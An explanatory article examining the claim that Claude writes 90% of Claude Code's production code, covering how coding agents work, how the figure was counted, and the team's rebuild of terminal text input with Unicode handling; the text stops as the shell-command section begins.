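# The Claude Code team's claim that Claude writes 90% of its production code

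## Claude Code, its team and Adam Wolff's talk

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude family of language models. It lets a language model work on software by reading and editing files, running commands and acting on the results. Anthropic first released it in February 2025 as a program for the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. The team that builds Claude Code also uses it for that work. In November 2025 Adam Wolff, an engineer on the team, told a conference audience that 90% of the code the team ships is "written by or with Claude". In the talk, *Engineering at AI Speed*, Wolff also argued that writing code no longer determines how fast a software project moves, and supported this with three examples of engineering work on Claude Code.

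Judging either claim requires some knowledge of how a coding agent works and what happens to code after it is written and before a user runs it.

### How a coding agent fixes a bug

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can suggest a correction to a program, but a person has to paste the suggestion into the right file and test it. A coding agent gives the model tools for doing this. The model's output can include a request to open a file or run a command. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer with no further requests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls the surrounding software the "agentic harness". Strictly speaking, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

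Suppose a user complains that file names with a space in them come out cut short when she presses Tab to complete them. An engineer opens a terminal in the project's folder, starts Claude Code and types in the complaint, more or less as the user wrote it. Each session starts without any memory of earlier conversations, apart from notes that the harness loads at the beginning, such as a file of standing instructions for the project. The work might then go like this:

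1. The model requests a search for the code that handles completion, and the harness returns the matching lines.
2. The model opens the two or three files that look relevant and finds a line that splits the typed text at every space.
3. It writes a test, which is a short piece of code that tries to complete a name with a space in it and checks the result. The test fails, so the bug is real and the model can reproduce it.
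4. It edits the faulty line and runs the test again. This time the test passes.
5. It runs the rest of the project's tests. One of them now fails, because another feature depended on the old way of splitting text. The model reads the error message, makes a narrower edit and reruns the tests until they all pass.

Anthropic groups such steps into three phases (gathering context, taking action and verifying results), which it says blend into each other. An agent differs most from a chatbot in the last step of the example. A chatbot would have stopped at the first plausible edit, and the engineer or a user would have discovered the second broken feature later.

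The engineer can interrupt at any point and redirect the work. How much she has to approve depends on the settings. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In auto mode, which recent versions usually start in, a classifier checks most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Claude Code also copies each file before changing it, so the engineer can undo edits, but not actions on a remote system such as a database. Early users supervised it much more closely. In an interview that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) published as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, recalled that in early 2025 she read every permission request "extremely carefully" and often refused.

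The fix exists only on one engineer's machine. To get it to users, she, or Claude Code at her request, first makes a commit, which records the change in the project's history. She or Claude Code then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the team's shared code. This triggers continuous integration (CI), in which servers automatically build the program with the change and run the tests. A person or a program also reviews the change. If it passes the tests and review, the team merges it into the shared code. Users still have the old behaviour until the team makes a release, a new version that their machines download. Production code is the code in the released product, as opposed to one-off scripts and experiments.

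To revert is to undo a merged change. A feature flag turns a feature on or off without a new release, so a team can try it on a few people or withdraw it quickly. "Unship" is Wolff's word for removing a feature that has already reached users.

### From a music experiment to a product

Claude Code began as Boris Cherny's attempt to learn Anthropic's API. Cherny joined the company in September 2024 after five years at Meta and worked in Labs, a very small group that built experimental products. He said in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that he built the first prototype in a couple of days. It ran in the terminal because a program there needs no graphical interface, so it took the least work to build.

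One early use was asking Claude what music was playing. Claude answered by writing a small script, in a language Cherny did not know, that queried the music player. Cherny had not thought of using code to answer that question. The decisive change came a little later, when the tool could access the terminal and write code. It then "just felt very useful", Cherny told the podcast Latent Space in *Claude Code*.

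Cherny says this worked because the models of late 2024 could already do more than any product let them do. Coding products at the time mostly finished the line a programmer was typing, and nobody had built one that let the model open files and run commands by itself.

Colleagues who sat near Cherny were the first to use the tool, followed by a wider group. When Anthropic released a version to all its staff, 20% of the engineers used it on the first day, according to Platformer. Cherny recalled in Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked whether somebody was forcing engineers to use it. Nobody was, though it helped that staff paid nothing, while outside customers were spending about $6 a day each in 2025. The first team was Cherny, Sid Bidasaria and a third engineer. Wu joined after sending Cherny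 a lot of feedback as a user.

Anthropic released Claude Code to the public on 24 February 2025, according to Willison's (2025) *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. Anthropic's announcement, which has the same title, led with a new model and introduced the agent further down as a "limited research preview". It described the agent as already indispensable to Anthropic's own team, especially for debugging, large reorganisations of existing code and development that starts from tests. In early testing, the agent had finished in one pass some tasks that would normally take 45 minutes or more by hand.

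Claude Code became generally available in May 2025. By September it was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and usage had grown more than tenfold in three months, according to *How Claude Code is built* (2025). This commercial success matters for reading Wolff's figure, because the statement that Claude writes most of Claude Code is both a report on how the team works and very good advertising for its product.

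### How the team builds Claude Code with Claude Code

Software companies call it dogfooding when staff use their own product in daily work. Anthropic's employees call themselves ants, so they call it "antfooding". Unusually, the Claude Code team can also use its product to improve that product, because it is a tool for building software. An engineer who finds the agent irritating in the morning can use it to fix the problem and have colleagues trying the fix that afternoon.

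Wu said in Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It* (2025), published three weeks before Wolff's talk, that the internal feedback channel received a message every five minutes. The technical publisher O'Reilly later reported a similar rate, around the clock, with new internal versions going out many times a day. It also relayed Wu's story about a small bug she had accidentally introduced in how the program suggests text. By the time she turned to it, the bug was gone. A colleague had scheduled Claude Code to scan the channel for complaints that nobody had answered within 24 hours and to open a pull request for each. Wu learned this when her own Claude session found the colleague's fix in the shared code.

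New features also go first to Anthropic's employees and a few early customers, and the team tracks how many people use each feature and how many keep using it. Wu told Willison that a feature has to meet a set threshold on both measures before its public release. This is a stricter test than asking colleagues whether they like a feature, but most of the testers still work at an AI company, and their machines and habits may differ from those of customers.

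People stayed involved in 2025, which the word "written" can obscure. According to Every, Claude did the first review of each pull request at Anthropic, and a human approved the merge. Answering a question after the talk, Wolff said he opens a session by asking Claude to brainstorm approaches to a problem. He usually has a preferred answer in mind already, and steers from there. With Claude's help, he had gone through its saved conversations to see which requests led to long stretches of useful independent work. The better ones stated a requirement together with a constraint and the reason for it. Wolff also admitted that he sometimes overuses Claude, for instance to rename variables when a text editor would be quicker.

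The team's planning changed along with its coding. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* says the Claude Code team once wrote a six-month roadmap that was out of date by the third month.

### Wolff, the talk and its dates

Before joining Anthropic, Wolff had a long record of working on software that other programmers build on. He was chief software architect at Laszlo Systems and then co-founded a startup, Sharegrove, which Facebook bought in 2010. At Facebook, he ran the product infrastructure group, the home of React and GraphQL, two widely used open source tools for building web applications. He was later head of engineering at Robinhood, the stock-trading company. QCon San Francisco's *Speaker* page lists him as an "individual contributor" at Anthropic, meaning an engineer who writes software and does not manage people.

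According to Wolff's conference abstract, *Engineering at AI Speed* (2025), most of that work goes into the part of Claude Code that runs shell commands, the process for building and releasing the program, and the installer and updater. Wolff therefore maintains the release process he talks about, and in two of his three engineering stories, he wrote the code that the team later threw away. This makes the talk good first-hand evidence of what happened. It is weaker evidence of how typical those events were, because Wolff picked them and called Claude Code "a special case".

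The abstract described a talk about simplicity, in which the key parts of Claude Code were a few basic programming patterns and the team worked fast because it deliberately chose simple solutions. Wolff withdrew this in the opening minute. After reviewing the team's code to prepare, he told the audience that the stories were "anything but simple" and that the real subject was how AI had moved the bottlenecks in software development.

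Wolff gave the talk on 18 November 2025 at QCon San Francisco, a conference for senior software engineers and team leads. InfoQ, a news site for software developers, published the video and transcript on 7 May 2026, and its page wrongly labels that date "Recorded at". By August 2026 the talk was circulating as news. The 90% figure is therefore from autumn 2025 and predates the Claude models of 2026, including Fable 5. Wu told Willison in July 2026 that, with Fable 5, the team could often get a whole feature from a single request.

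### What Wolff claimed

Wolff said that 90% of the code "we ship to production" is "written by or with Claude". He presented this as a figure the team calculates but did not explain the calculation.

Small changes in wording would change this claim. In Wolff's sentence, Claude writes the code that the team ships. Saying that AI tools ship 90% of the code would also credit them with deciding what to build, approving the merge and releasing the software, which Wolff did not claim. The words "or with" also matter because they include code that an engineer and Claude produced together, in any proportion. O'Reilly's article on Wu makes a broader claim, that Claude Code writes 90% of *Anthropic's* code. This covers the whole company and omits "with". It may have been accurate when O'Reilly published it, but Wolff's sentence doesn't support it.

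Wolff's second claim is that once an agent makes writing code almost effortless, the bottleneck shifts from that step to the feedback loop, the cycle of making a change, releasing it, learning from its use and deciding on the next one.

InfoQ's summary is slightly different, saying that the bottleneck moves to "architectural decision-making", the choice of how to structure a program. Wolff talks about architecture a good deal, but he treats an architectural choice as something a team can now test by building it and watching what users do, where it once had to settle the matter in advance through design documents and meetings. His evidence is the three stories: a rewrite of text input that went well, a system for running shell commands that the team had to redesign after people used it, and a database that lasted about two weeks.

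## What the 90 percent figure counts

Wolff said that the team calculates its figure but did not explain how. The result depends a great deal on which code the team includes in the total and how much of that code it credits to Claude.

Suppose a team merges 10,000 lines of code in a month. Claude wrote 5,000 of them, people typed 3,000, and other software generated the remaining 2,000. Most projects contain some generated files, such as a lock file, which the package installer writes automatically to record the exact version of every outside package the program uses. Of the 3,000 lines that people typed, 1,000 were engineers' rewrites of Claude's drafts. In the same month, Claude also writes 15,000 lines of scripts that the team never merges, such as a program that plots the results of one test and is never run again.

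| What the team counts | Claude's lines | All lines | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every merged line | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Merged lines without generated files | 5,000 | 8,000 | 62.5% |
| Merged lines without generated files, plus scripts | 20,000 | 23,000 | 87% |
| As above, with the joint lines credited to Claude | 21,000 | 23,000 | 91% |

The team did the same work in every row. Its manager could truthfully say that Claude writes half of the team's merged code, or that Claude wrote or helped write 91% of all the code produced that month. Most of the gap comes from the scripts. Without them, crediting Claude with the joint lines raises the share only from 62.5% to 75%.

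### From a forecast to a figure

The 90 percent figure began as a forecast about programming in general. In March 2025 Dario Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, whose president asked him what AI would do to jobs. According to the transcript in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei replied that he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He didn't limit this to Anthropic or specify which code he meant. He said a programmer would still have to specify what the program should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure, though he expected AI to take over those tasks later.

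Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, collected Amodei's later statements for Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which appeared in October 2025. In September, when the six months were up, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. If Claude writes 70% of the code, people write 30%, which is three times their share if Claude writes 90%. Amodei also complained that people had thought the forecast was wrong because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers.

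In October, on stage with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, Amodei said that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei answered "on many teams", and added that it was not uniform. This is a much smaller claim, since many teams can reach 90% while the company as a whole falls well short. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* left out this qualification in the headline and changed "many teams" to "most teams" in the text.

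That month, Boris Cherny, who led the Claude Code team, declined to give a percentage. He told NPR, in a story Michigan Public ran as *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), that Claude Code wrote "most code", but that the team was "still working on the science" needed for a precise number. About a month later, Wolff said at QCon, "We calculate that 90%". The team may have finished that work by then, or Wolff may have used a working number that Cherny hadn't wanted to give a reporter. Neither has publicly explained the difference.

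### Greenblatt's estimate of the company average

Greenblatt set out to check whether the forecast had come true. He read it charitably, as a statement about Anthropic alone, and reached three estimates:

- On a minority of Anthropic's teams, AI wrote around 90% of the merged lines.
- Across the company, the average was "much less than 90%, more like 50%".
- Counting all code that was of any use, including scripts that somebody ran once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

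He counted the kind of code that Anthropic's employees sometimes write, or might have written without AI, and used what they merged as the likely measure. He left out code that models produce during training. He also left out data that a model generates for training other models, which can be enormous in volume and which no employee would have typed. His rule was generous to Amodei in one respect, because it counted in full any tool that Claude built and somebody merged, even if an engineer would never have bothered to build it by hand.

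The estimates rest on fairly thin public evidence. Greenblatt listed Amodei's three statements, private discussions with Anthropic employees, and an employee's remark at a conference called The Curve that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, which Greenblatt considered false. The 50% must come mainly from the private discussions, because none of the public statements contains it. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what the employees told him, or whether they had seen company-wide data or were judging from their own teams. The 50% is an informed estimate by an outsider with good contacts, and a reader who doubts it has no calculation to inspect. The same is true of Wolff's 90%.

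The two numbers don't conflict. If the teams at 90% produced a fifth of Anthropic's merged lines, the other teams would need to average 40% for the company to come out at 50%. Wolff's team is an obvious candidate for the high group because it dogfoods constantly. Greenblatt pointed out that dogfooding can itself raise the share, because engineers give the agent work partly to learn what it can do. This was one of his reasons for guessing that the engineers' speed had less than doubled.

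He also criticised Amodei for calling the forecast "absolutely true", partly withdrawing that in answer to a question, and never clearly correcting the record. Amodei had an incentive to make both his forecast and AI progress look good. Redwood Research therefore asked Anthropic to publish the share in a formal document, such as the system card for a new model, and to state exactly what it had measured. Anthropic did roughly this in a footnote in 2026.

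### One hundred percent, and 70 to 90

In January 2026 Cherny wrote on X that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months and that he no longer made even small edits by hand. He had shipped 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that. He put the share for Anthropic as a whole at "pretty much 100%". Nolan (2026) reported these posts for Fortune in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the share was 70% to 90% across the company and about 90% for Claude Code.

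The spokesperson's range is better evidence for the company as a whole, because the spokesperson was answering a reporter's question about exactly this, while Cherny was writing a quick reply on social media. Amodei had given the same range in September, so either the share had barely changed in four months or nobody had narrowed the estimate.

Cherny's personal 100% is consistent with 90% for his team. As his pull requests suggest, a share of lines gives the most weight to whoever merges the most lines, and those people are likely to be the heaviest users of Claude. If five engineers each write 100 lines a day by hand and five others each merge 900 lines a day from Claude, Claude's share is 90%, even though half the team still writes code by hand. A team's percentage alone therefore can't show how many of its engineers have changed how they work.

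Figures from other companies were lower at the time. Nolan cited about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025. He also cited a study in the journal *Science* that estimated that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions (named blocks of code) by American programmers on GitHub, a site where many programmers publish their code. Google reported 25% in October 2024, 50% in late 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to TechSpot. These numbers shouldn't be used to rank the companies, because each may have counted differently, and changing the counting rule alone moved the invented team's figure from 50% to 91%.

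### What a share of lines leaves out

Amodei himself has played down the measure. In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that his forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. This time he specified that he had meant lines of code, which he called "a very weak criterion". Wolff's figure corresponds to that criterion, the lowest of those Amodei listed. The next is 100% of the lines, which he considered a big difference in productivity. Then comes 90% of everything a software engineer does from start to finish, including setting up machines, testing features and writing memos, followed by all of it. A 90% fall in the demand for software engineers would come later still.

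Patel objected that compilers already write all the lines of software. A compiler is a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can run. If we count those instructions, people stopped writing most software decades ago, but nobody concludes that compilers do nearly all the work of software engineering. Amodei agreed. This shows why a tool can write a high share of the lines while doing a small share of the difficult work. The comparison isn't perfect, because a compiler translates decisions that the programmer has already made, while an agent makes many small decisions of its own, such as which files to change and how to handle an error.

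The total also changes when code becomes easier to produce. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), which revisited the forecast a year later, suggested that people might be writing about as many lines as before while AI added perhaps ten times as many, much of it in programs that nobody would otherwise have written. If a team still writes its usual 1,000 lines a month by hand and Claude adds 9,000 lines of new tests, internal tools and small features, Claude's share is 90%, even though it has not replaced any of the team's handwritten code. The additions may be well worth having, but most people take "Claude writes 90% of the code" to mean that Claude has taken over nine-tenths of the work the team used to do.

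### More than 80% of merged lines

*When AI builds itself*, a report by the part of Anthropic that studies AI's effects on society, the Anthropic Institute, gives the most precise number so far. As of May 2026, Claude had authored "more than 80%" of the code that Anthropic merged. Before Claude Code's release in February 2025, the share had been in the low single digits. Amodei's forecast of 90% in three to six months was therefore very bold for his own company, which had only just begun to use Claude Code, the tool that would raise the share.

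The Institute reported a lower number than the company's leaders had been giving for months. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, was giving a figure of more than 90% at about this time. According to a footnote, the leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the Institute counted only lines merged to production that it could attribute to Claude. In the invented example, this is the difference between the third row of the table and the first.

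According to the footnote, the Institute's measure is conservative in two other ways. The system that attributes lines to Claude has gaps, so it misses some of Claude's work. The lines it doesn't attribute to Claude also include generated code and other material that no person typed, so "more than 80% Claude" doesn't mean that people wrote nearly 20%. If generated files made up 11% of the merged lines, excluding them would raise Claude's share from 80% to about 90%. Anthropic hasn't published the size of either effect.

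The footnote mostly supports Greenblatt's reading. He had written that the share would be near 90% only if one-off scripts were counted, and Anthropic now says its leaders were counting them. A listener in 2025 could not have known this, because Amodei did not mention scripts in the three statements Greenblatt quoted. The Institute's numbers also make the 50% estimate more believable. A straight line from 3% in February 2025 to 80% in May 2026 passes through 44% in October 2025. The real path was surely not straight, but if the average was 90% that October, either the share fell afterwards or the 2026 count missed a great deal.

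Greenblatt had expected the forecast to take 9 to 15 months to come true at Anthropic on a reasonable definition, or until between December 2025 and June 2026. May 2026 was the fourteenth month. Even the best published number can't quite settle whether Anthropic had reached 90% by then, because the answer depends on those generated files and attribution gaps.

The number of lines merged allows a rough check on whether Claude's lines replaced human ones. The typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of those lines, the other 20% could still have been 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Some of that 20% is generated code or work by Claude that the system missed, and people may well have typed less than before. But most of the rise in Claude's share came from growth in the total, much as Daring Fireball had supposed.

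### What a stated method looks like

Anthropic does publish a detailed counting method, in the instructions for a feature it sells to customers. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* introduces a dashboard that shows a company how much of its merged code involved Claude Code. The dashboard counts code only when Anthropic is highly confident that the agent was involved.

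According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, when a team merges a pull request, the software extracts the lines that the request added. It then compares them with what Claude produced in Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and 2 days after it. The comparison ignores differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters, so a line still matches if an engineer has only tidied it. The software skips lock files, build products and other generated files.

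Only added lines count, so deleting obsolete code doesn't affect the figure, whoever does it. If an engineer thoroughly rewrites Claude's draft, the result may no longer match the draft and would then count as human-written, even though both worked on it. Code from a session more than three weeks before the merge isn't credited to Claude either. Most of these rules lower Claude's share, but excluding generated files raises it.

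The method also labels a whole pull request as assisted if it contains assisted lines. If Claude wrote one line in each of ten 100-line pull requests, 100% of the pull requests would count as assisted, but only 1% of the lines. According to Willison, Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works inside the chat program Slack, was landing 65% of the product engineering pull requests on Wolff's team in July 2026. This does not show that Claude's share had dropped from 90%. The two numbers can both be right, because the 65% counts pull requests and covers only one of the ways the team uses Claude.

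Anthropic's customers can look up how the dashboard calculates its percentage, but there is no sign that Wolff's team used the same rules for its own figure in November 2025.

### Which readings Wolff's words allow

Wolff's claim covers code that "we ship to production", written "by or with Claude". "We" is the Claude Code team, so the claim does not depend on the company average. "Ship to production" excludes one-off scripts and experiments, which inflated the figure most in the invented example and which Anthropic says its leaders' estimates included. In this respect, Wolff's claim is stricter than Amodei's.

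"Or with" loosens the claim further, because it sets no minimum for Claude's contribution. The claim would be true if, of every 100 lines the team shipped, Claude wrote 85 alone, an engineer and Claude worked on 5 together, and people wrote the other 10. It would also be true if Claude wrote only 40 lines alone and had some part in another 50. At the weakest, "with" could cover a change that an engineer typed after discussing it with Claude. Nearly all of Wolff's own code would qualify on that reading, since he habitually brainstorms with Claude first, and 90% would be a surprisingly low figure for the team.

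Wolff also didn't specify the unit, which might have been lines or pull requests, or say how the team treats generated files. He gave no period either, so the figure could describe a recent month's changes or the whole program as it stood. This probably makes little difference for a product less than a year past its first release, but it would make a large one for Anthropic as a whole, which has code going back to 2021.

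Later statements from the company lean towards the stronger reading. In January 2026, according to Nolan, the spokesperson said that Claude Code itself wrote about 90% of its code, with no mention of joint work. In October, Wang (2026) again wrote, in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, that Claude produces "about 90 percent of Claude Code's own code". Claude Code has its own repository, separate from the one that holds most of Anthropic's code, so a count for this product would at least be simple.

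It's strange that the share stayed at about 90% between November 2025 and October 2026, because the models improved a great deal in that time and the team changed how it reviews code. The last tenth may consist of generated files and other lines that wouldn't count as Claude's work however much Claude improved. It's also possible that nobody has measured the share again. Wang introduces the figure with "We've said before", which sounds more like a repeated talking point than a new count.

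On the available evidence, Claude very likely wrote or helped write about 90% of the code the team was releasing in autumn 2025. It probably wrote most of that by itself, since the team's leader stopped editing by hand at around the same time. How much Claude wrote alone and how much people wrote with its help remains unknown, but Anthropic could explain this in a paragraph like those it already writes for its customers.

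## Rebuilding text input: a rewrite that worked

Wolff's first story is about the text input, where users type their requests to Claude. Terminal programs usually handle typing with a ready-made library, which programmers generally advise against replacing. The Claude Code team replaced it anyway. Wolff called the result "a huge win", though it introduced several bugs that the team discovered only after the product began to spread internationally.

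### What Readline provides

The usual library is Readline, a decades-old C library from GNU, the free software project. A program calls Readline, the user types and edits a line of text, and Readline returns it when she presses Enter. The manual lists many editing keys. Ctrl-A moves the cursor to the start of the line and Ctrl-E to the end. Ctrl-K cuts everything after the cursor and Ctrl-Y pastes it back. Other keys move by whole words, undo the last edit or search through earlier commands. Programmers use these keys in the terminal all day without thinking about them.

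Claude Code has to react before the user presses Enter. A slash opens a menu of commands, an @ starts a search for file names on the user's disk, and Tab completes a name. The team therefore wanted its own code to receive and handle every keystroke. As a result, Readline's features, such as Ctrl-K, no longer worked unless someone wrote code for them.

The usual warning against rebuilding text input comes from experience. In the essay *text editing hates you too*, a programmer recalls allowing two weeks to rebuild text selection for a browser-based editor, then spending several years on it. Another engineer in the essay worked full time for a year and a half to move a custom text field to a newer Windows input system, and failed. Much of the difficulty comes from cases a newcomer wouldn't think of. For example, when one very long word runs over two rows, the end of the first row and the start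 of the second are the same position in the text, so the program needs extra information to draw the cursor in the right place.

### The first cursor class

Wolff wrote the replacement as one of his first contributions to Claude Code, about two months before the public release. It was a class of about 300 lines. A class is a unit of code that combines data with the operations on it. This one combined text and a cursor with operations such as moving the cursor and deleting text.

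The class also had to wrap text into rows, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose the window is 10 columns wide and the text is "the cat sat down". The first 10 characters are "the cat sa", so the row fills up before the end of "sat". The program then has to go back and move the whole word to the second row.

Wolff made the class immutable, so a cursor never changes after the program creates it. If a cursor is at position 5 in "hello" and the user presses the left arrow, the class creates a second cursor at position 4 and leaves the first unchanged. Other parts of the program still using the first cursor can rely on it to stay the same.

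This makes testing easy, because the result of an operation depends only on the cursor it starts from. A test could create a cursor at the end of "hello world", move it back one word, delete everything after it and check that "hello " remains, with the cursor at position 6. The test needs no keyboard or screen. Wolff's class could also render the text with the cursor in it, so a test could check what the user would see.

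### Vim mode in one pull request

Around the time of the public release, a colleague added Vim mode. Vim is a text editor in which keys act as commands until the user switches to typing text. For example, x deletes a character and $ moves to the end of the line. Many programmers, including Wolff, strongly prefer to edit this way. The colleague submitted everything in one pull request, with many tests and code that was perhaps longer than the original class. Wolff took this as a sign that the design was right, since the class could already perform the movements and deletions that make up most Vim commands.

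Wolff's claim that Vim mode is something "you really can't do easily" with a library like Readline is too strong as a general statement. Readline has its own vi mode (vi is the editor Vim grew out of), which a user can turn on with one line in a settings file. The hard part would presumably have been making that mode work alongside Claude Code's menus.

The single pull request was also only a first version. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists Vim bindings in version 0.2.34, movement by words in May 2025, and in July the commands c, which changes text, and f and t, which jump to a given letter. The mode was still gaining features a year later. According to Anthropic's *interactive mode* documentation, a user can now make a quick double tap of j act as the Escape key. Claude Code shows the first j as ordinary text and removes it if another j follows within a second.

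### When one character is not one column

Wolff says that about two months after the release, when people in other countries were taking up Claude Code, the team learned why programmers avoid rebuilding input. The reason he gave was Unicode, the standard that assigns a number, or code point, to each character in the world's writing systems. What a reader sees as one character may consist of several code points. A terminal draws text on a grid of equal cells, and some characters take up two.

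JavaScript, the language that Claude Code runs in, adds another count. It measures a string in 16-bit units, and most emoji need two units per code point. The same short text can therefore have four different lengths:

| Text | JavaScript units | Code points | Visible characters | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| é as a single code point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| é as e plus a separate accent | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
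| 橋 (Chinese for "bridge") | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 🧑‍🌾 (farmer) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The farmer emoji consists of a person, an invisible joiner and an ear of rice. The problem doesn't show up in English text because all four numbers are the same, as in the first row. A program that assumes they always match will draw the cursor at column 5 after five Chinese characters, when the text ends at column 10. If it deletes one unit from the end of the farmer, it removes half of the ear of rice's code point and leaves an invalid fragment. *My Favorite Bugs* (2026) describes such a fault in a shared text editor, where inserting one emoji next to another could split the pair of units that made up one code point.

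The 2 in the last row is only the width a terminal should show. In *Grapheme Clusters and Terminal Emulators*, Hashimoto (2023) tested the farmer emoji in 14 terminal programs. It took up two columns in five of them, four in seven, five in one and six in another. Terminals have changed since then, but according to terminfo-dev, a reference site on terminal features, there is still no single standard for the width of such combinations. If the width Claude Code calculates differs from the terminal's by even one column, everything after that point on the row is out of place, and careful code in the cursor class can't entirely prevent this.

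### Grapheme clusters and the End key

The team's first fix was to move the cursor by grapheme clusters, which are sequences of code points that the software treats as one visible character. The Unicode Consortium (2025) publishes rules for finding the boundaries between clusters. For example, the rules forbid a break before a combining accent or a joiner, or between a joiner and the emoji that follows it. The farmer emoji is therefore one cluster, and the right arrow key moves the cursor past all three of its code points at once. Wolff said the change was complicated but, with thorough tests, went in fairly quickly.

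Then a user reported that the End key did not take the cursor to the end of the line. The team traced this to the two ways of writing é shown in the table. Wolff did not explain the fault step by step, but a mismatch between two lengths would produce it. The word "cafés" has five code points if é is a single code point and six if the accent is separate. If one part of the program takes the length from the shorter version and another moves the cursor to position 5 in the longer version, the cursor stops before the s.

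The team fixed this by normalizing the text, which means converting it to one agreed form. They chose Normalization Form C (NFC), which breaks characters into their parts, puts any accents in a standard order and then recombines them wherever Unicode has a single code point for the result. Both versions of é become that single code point. Grapheme clusters are still needed because some combinations, such as g with two dots over it, have no single code point and remain as two.

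Normalizing the text once is also not enough. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns that joining two normalized strings can produce one that isn't normalized. For example, the letter a and a separate circumflex are each in NFC, but when joined they have to become â to stay in NFC. Every insertion into the input box joins strings in this way, so the code has to check the join each time. This is a good reason to let only one piece of code edit the text. The team did something close to that by moving a good deal of functionality into a new class and hiding the details from the rest of the program. The fix added a few hundred lines of code with many more tests.

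The public record gives only a rough check on these dates. Anthropic's changelog entry for 24 June 2025, four months after the release, lists better cursor movement in Chinese, Japanese and Korean text, but this may be a later fix than the ones Wolff described.

### Doing layout only when needed

The last problem was speed. Typing became increasingly slow as Claude Code did more work in the background. The class was part of the cause, because it wrapped the whole text every time it created a cursor, and an immutable design creates a new cursor for every operation. Even pressing the left arrow, which changes no text, triggered a complete new layout.

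The colleague who had written Vim mode changed the class so that it worked out the rows only when the program had to draw them, not every time it created a cursor. If a Vim command takes three steps, for example, the old version wrapped the text three times, while the new version can wrap it once at the end. The change took about a day. The colleague used a benchmark to measure speed and the existing tests to check whether a faster version had broken anything. Wolff gave no figures for the improvement.

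### The continuing cost

The team still has to make small fixes because of its decision. In July 2025 it made Ctrl-U the undo key. Three days later it moved undo to Ctrl-underscore, Readline's undo key, so that Ctrl-U could keep its existing function. In April 2026 it changed Ctrl-U again, to clear the whole input, and restored the old behaviour the next day. The same release made Ctrl-A and Ctrl-E match Readline in multiline text, 14 months after the product's first release, and fixed a message that overcounted characters when a user copied emoji.

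Some drawbacks of this approach mainly affect people who don't write in English. To type Chinese, people usually enter the pronunciation and pick from a list of matching characters, which a separate program displays next to the cursor. In the bug report *Cursor Agent CLI*, a user of a rival coding agent complained that this list appeared in the wrong place, apparently because the agent drew its own cursor and the terminal's real one was elsewhere.

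The warning against rebuilding input was therefore right about the amount of work. But each repair was small, and the team got menus, file search and a custom Vim mode in return. That looks worthwhile for a program people use mainly by typing.

### Why the work suited Claude

Wolff called Claude Code "a superstar" at the normalization work, and said AI helps most with this kind of development when it can run the tests and adjust the code. He also credited the design of the cursor class, which was self-contained and depended on no other software. He considered this ideal for both Claude and human developers.

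There are good reasons to believe him. An agent has to find and read the relevant code before it can change anything, and here that code was in one place. The tests also ran quickly and clearly passed or failed. Given a failing test for the End key, Claude could try a change, see which tests still failed and try again, without an engineer pressing keys and reporting what happened. Finally, much of the correct behaviour was already public. The Unicode Consortium supplies a file of test cases with the correct results for normalization, so nobody had to work them out.

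Anthropic promoted this way of working early on, when Cherny (2025) presented writing the test first as one of the practical uses of the tool in *Claude Code & the evolution of agentic coding*. Anthropic later reported in its *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap* (2026) that having a separate grader check an agent's work and send it back for revision raised success by up to 10 percentage points on the hardest problems in its internal benchmarks. A grader is less exact than a test, and 10 points is the best case, but with either one the agent benefits from learning that its first attempt was wrong.

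Wolff's story doesn't show how much time Claude saved. He did not say how many of the lines it wrote or how long the work would have taken by hand, and one good engineer could easily write a class of 300 lines. The later additions are better evidence of time saved, because a whole Vim mode in one pull request and a thorough optimisation in about a day are fast by most standards.

The tests made the repairs quick, but they did not find the faults. The original tests could pass while the End key was broken, because nobody had thought to include an accent as a separate code point until a user supplied the case. An agent that writes both the code and its tests can easily make the same omission in both. Tests are also useful only for the design they were written for. Wolff's first system for running shell commands had plenty of tests, and the team had to delete them along with the code.

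## Running shell commands: a first design replaced after use

Wolff's second story is about the part of Claude Code that runs commands. His first design was the obvious one, but it made Claude too slow, so he replaced it. The replacement was faster, but its first version ignored programmers' local settings, and dealing with those took months.

### What a shell does

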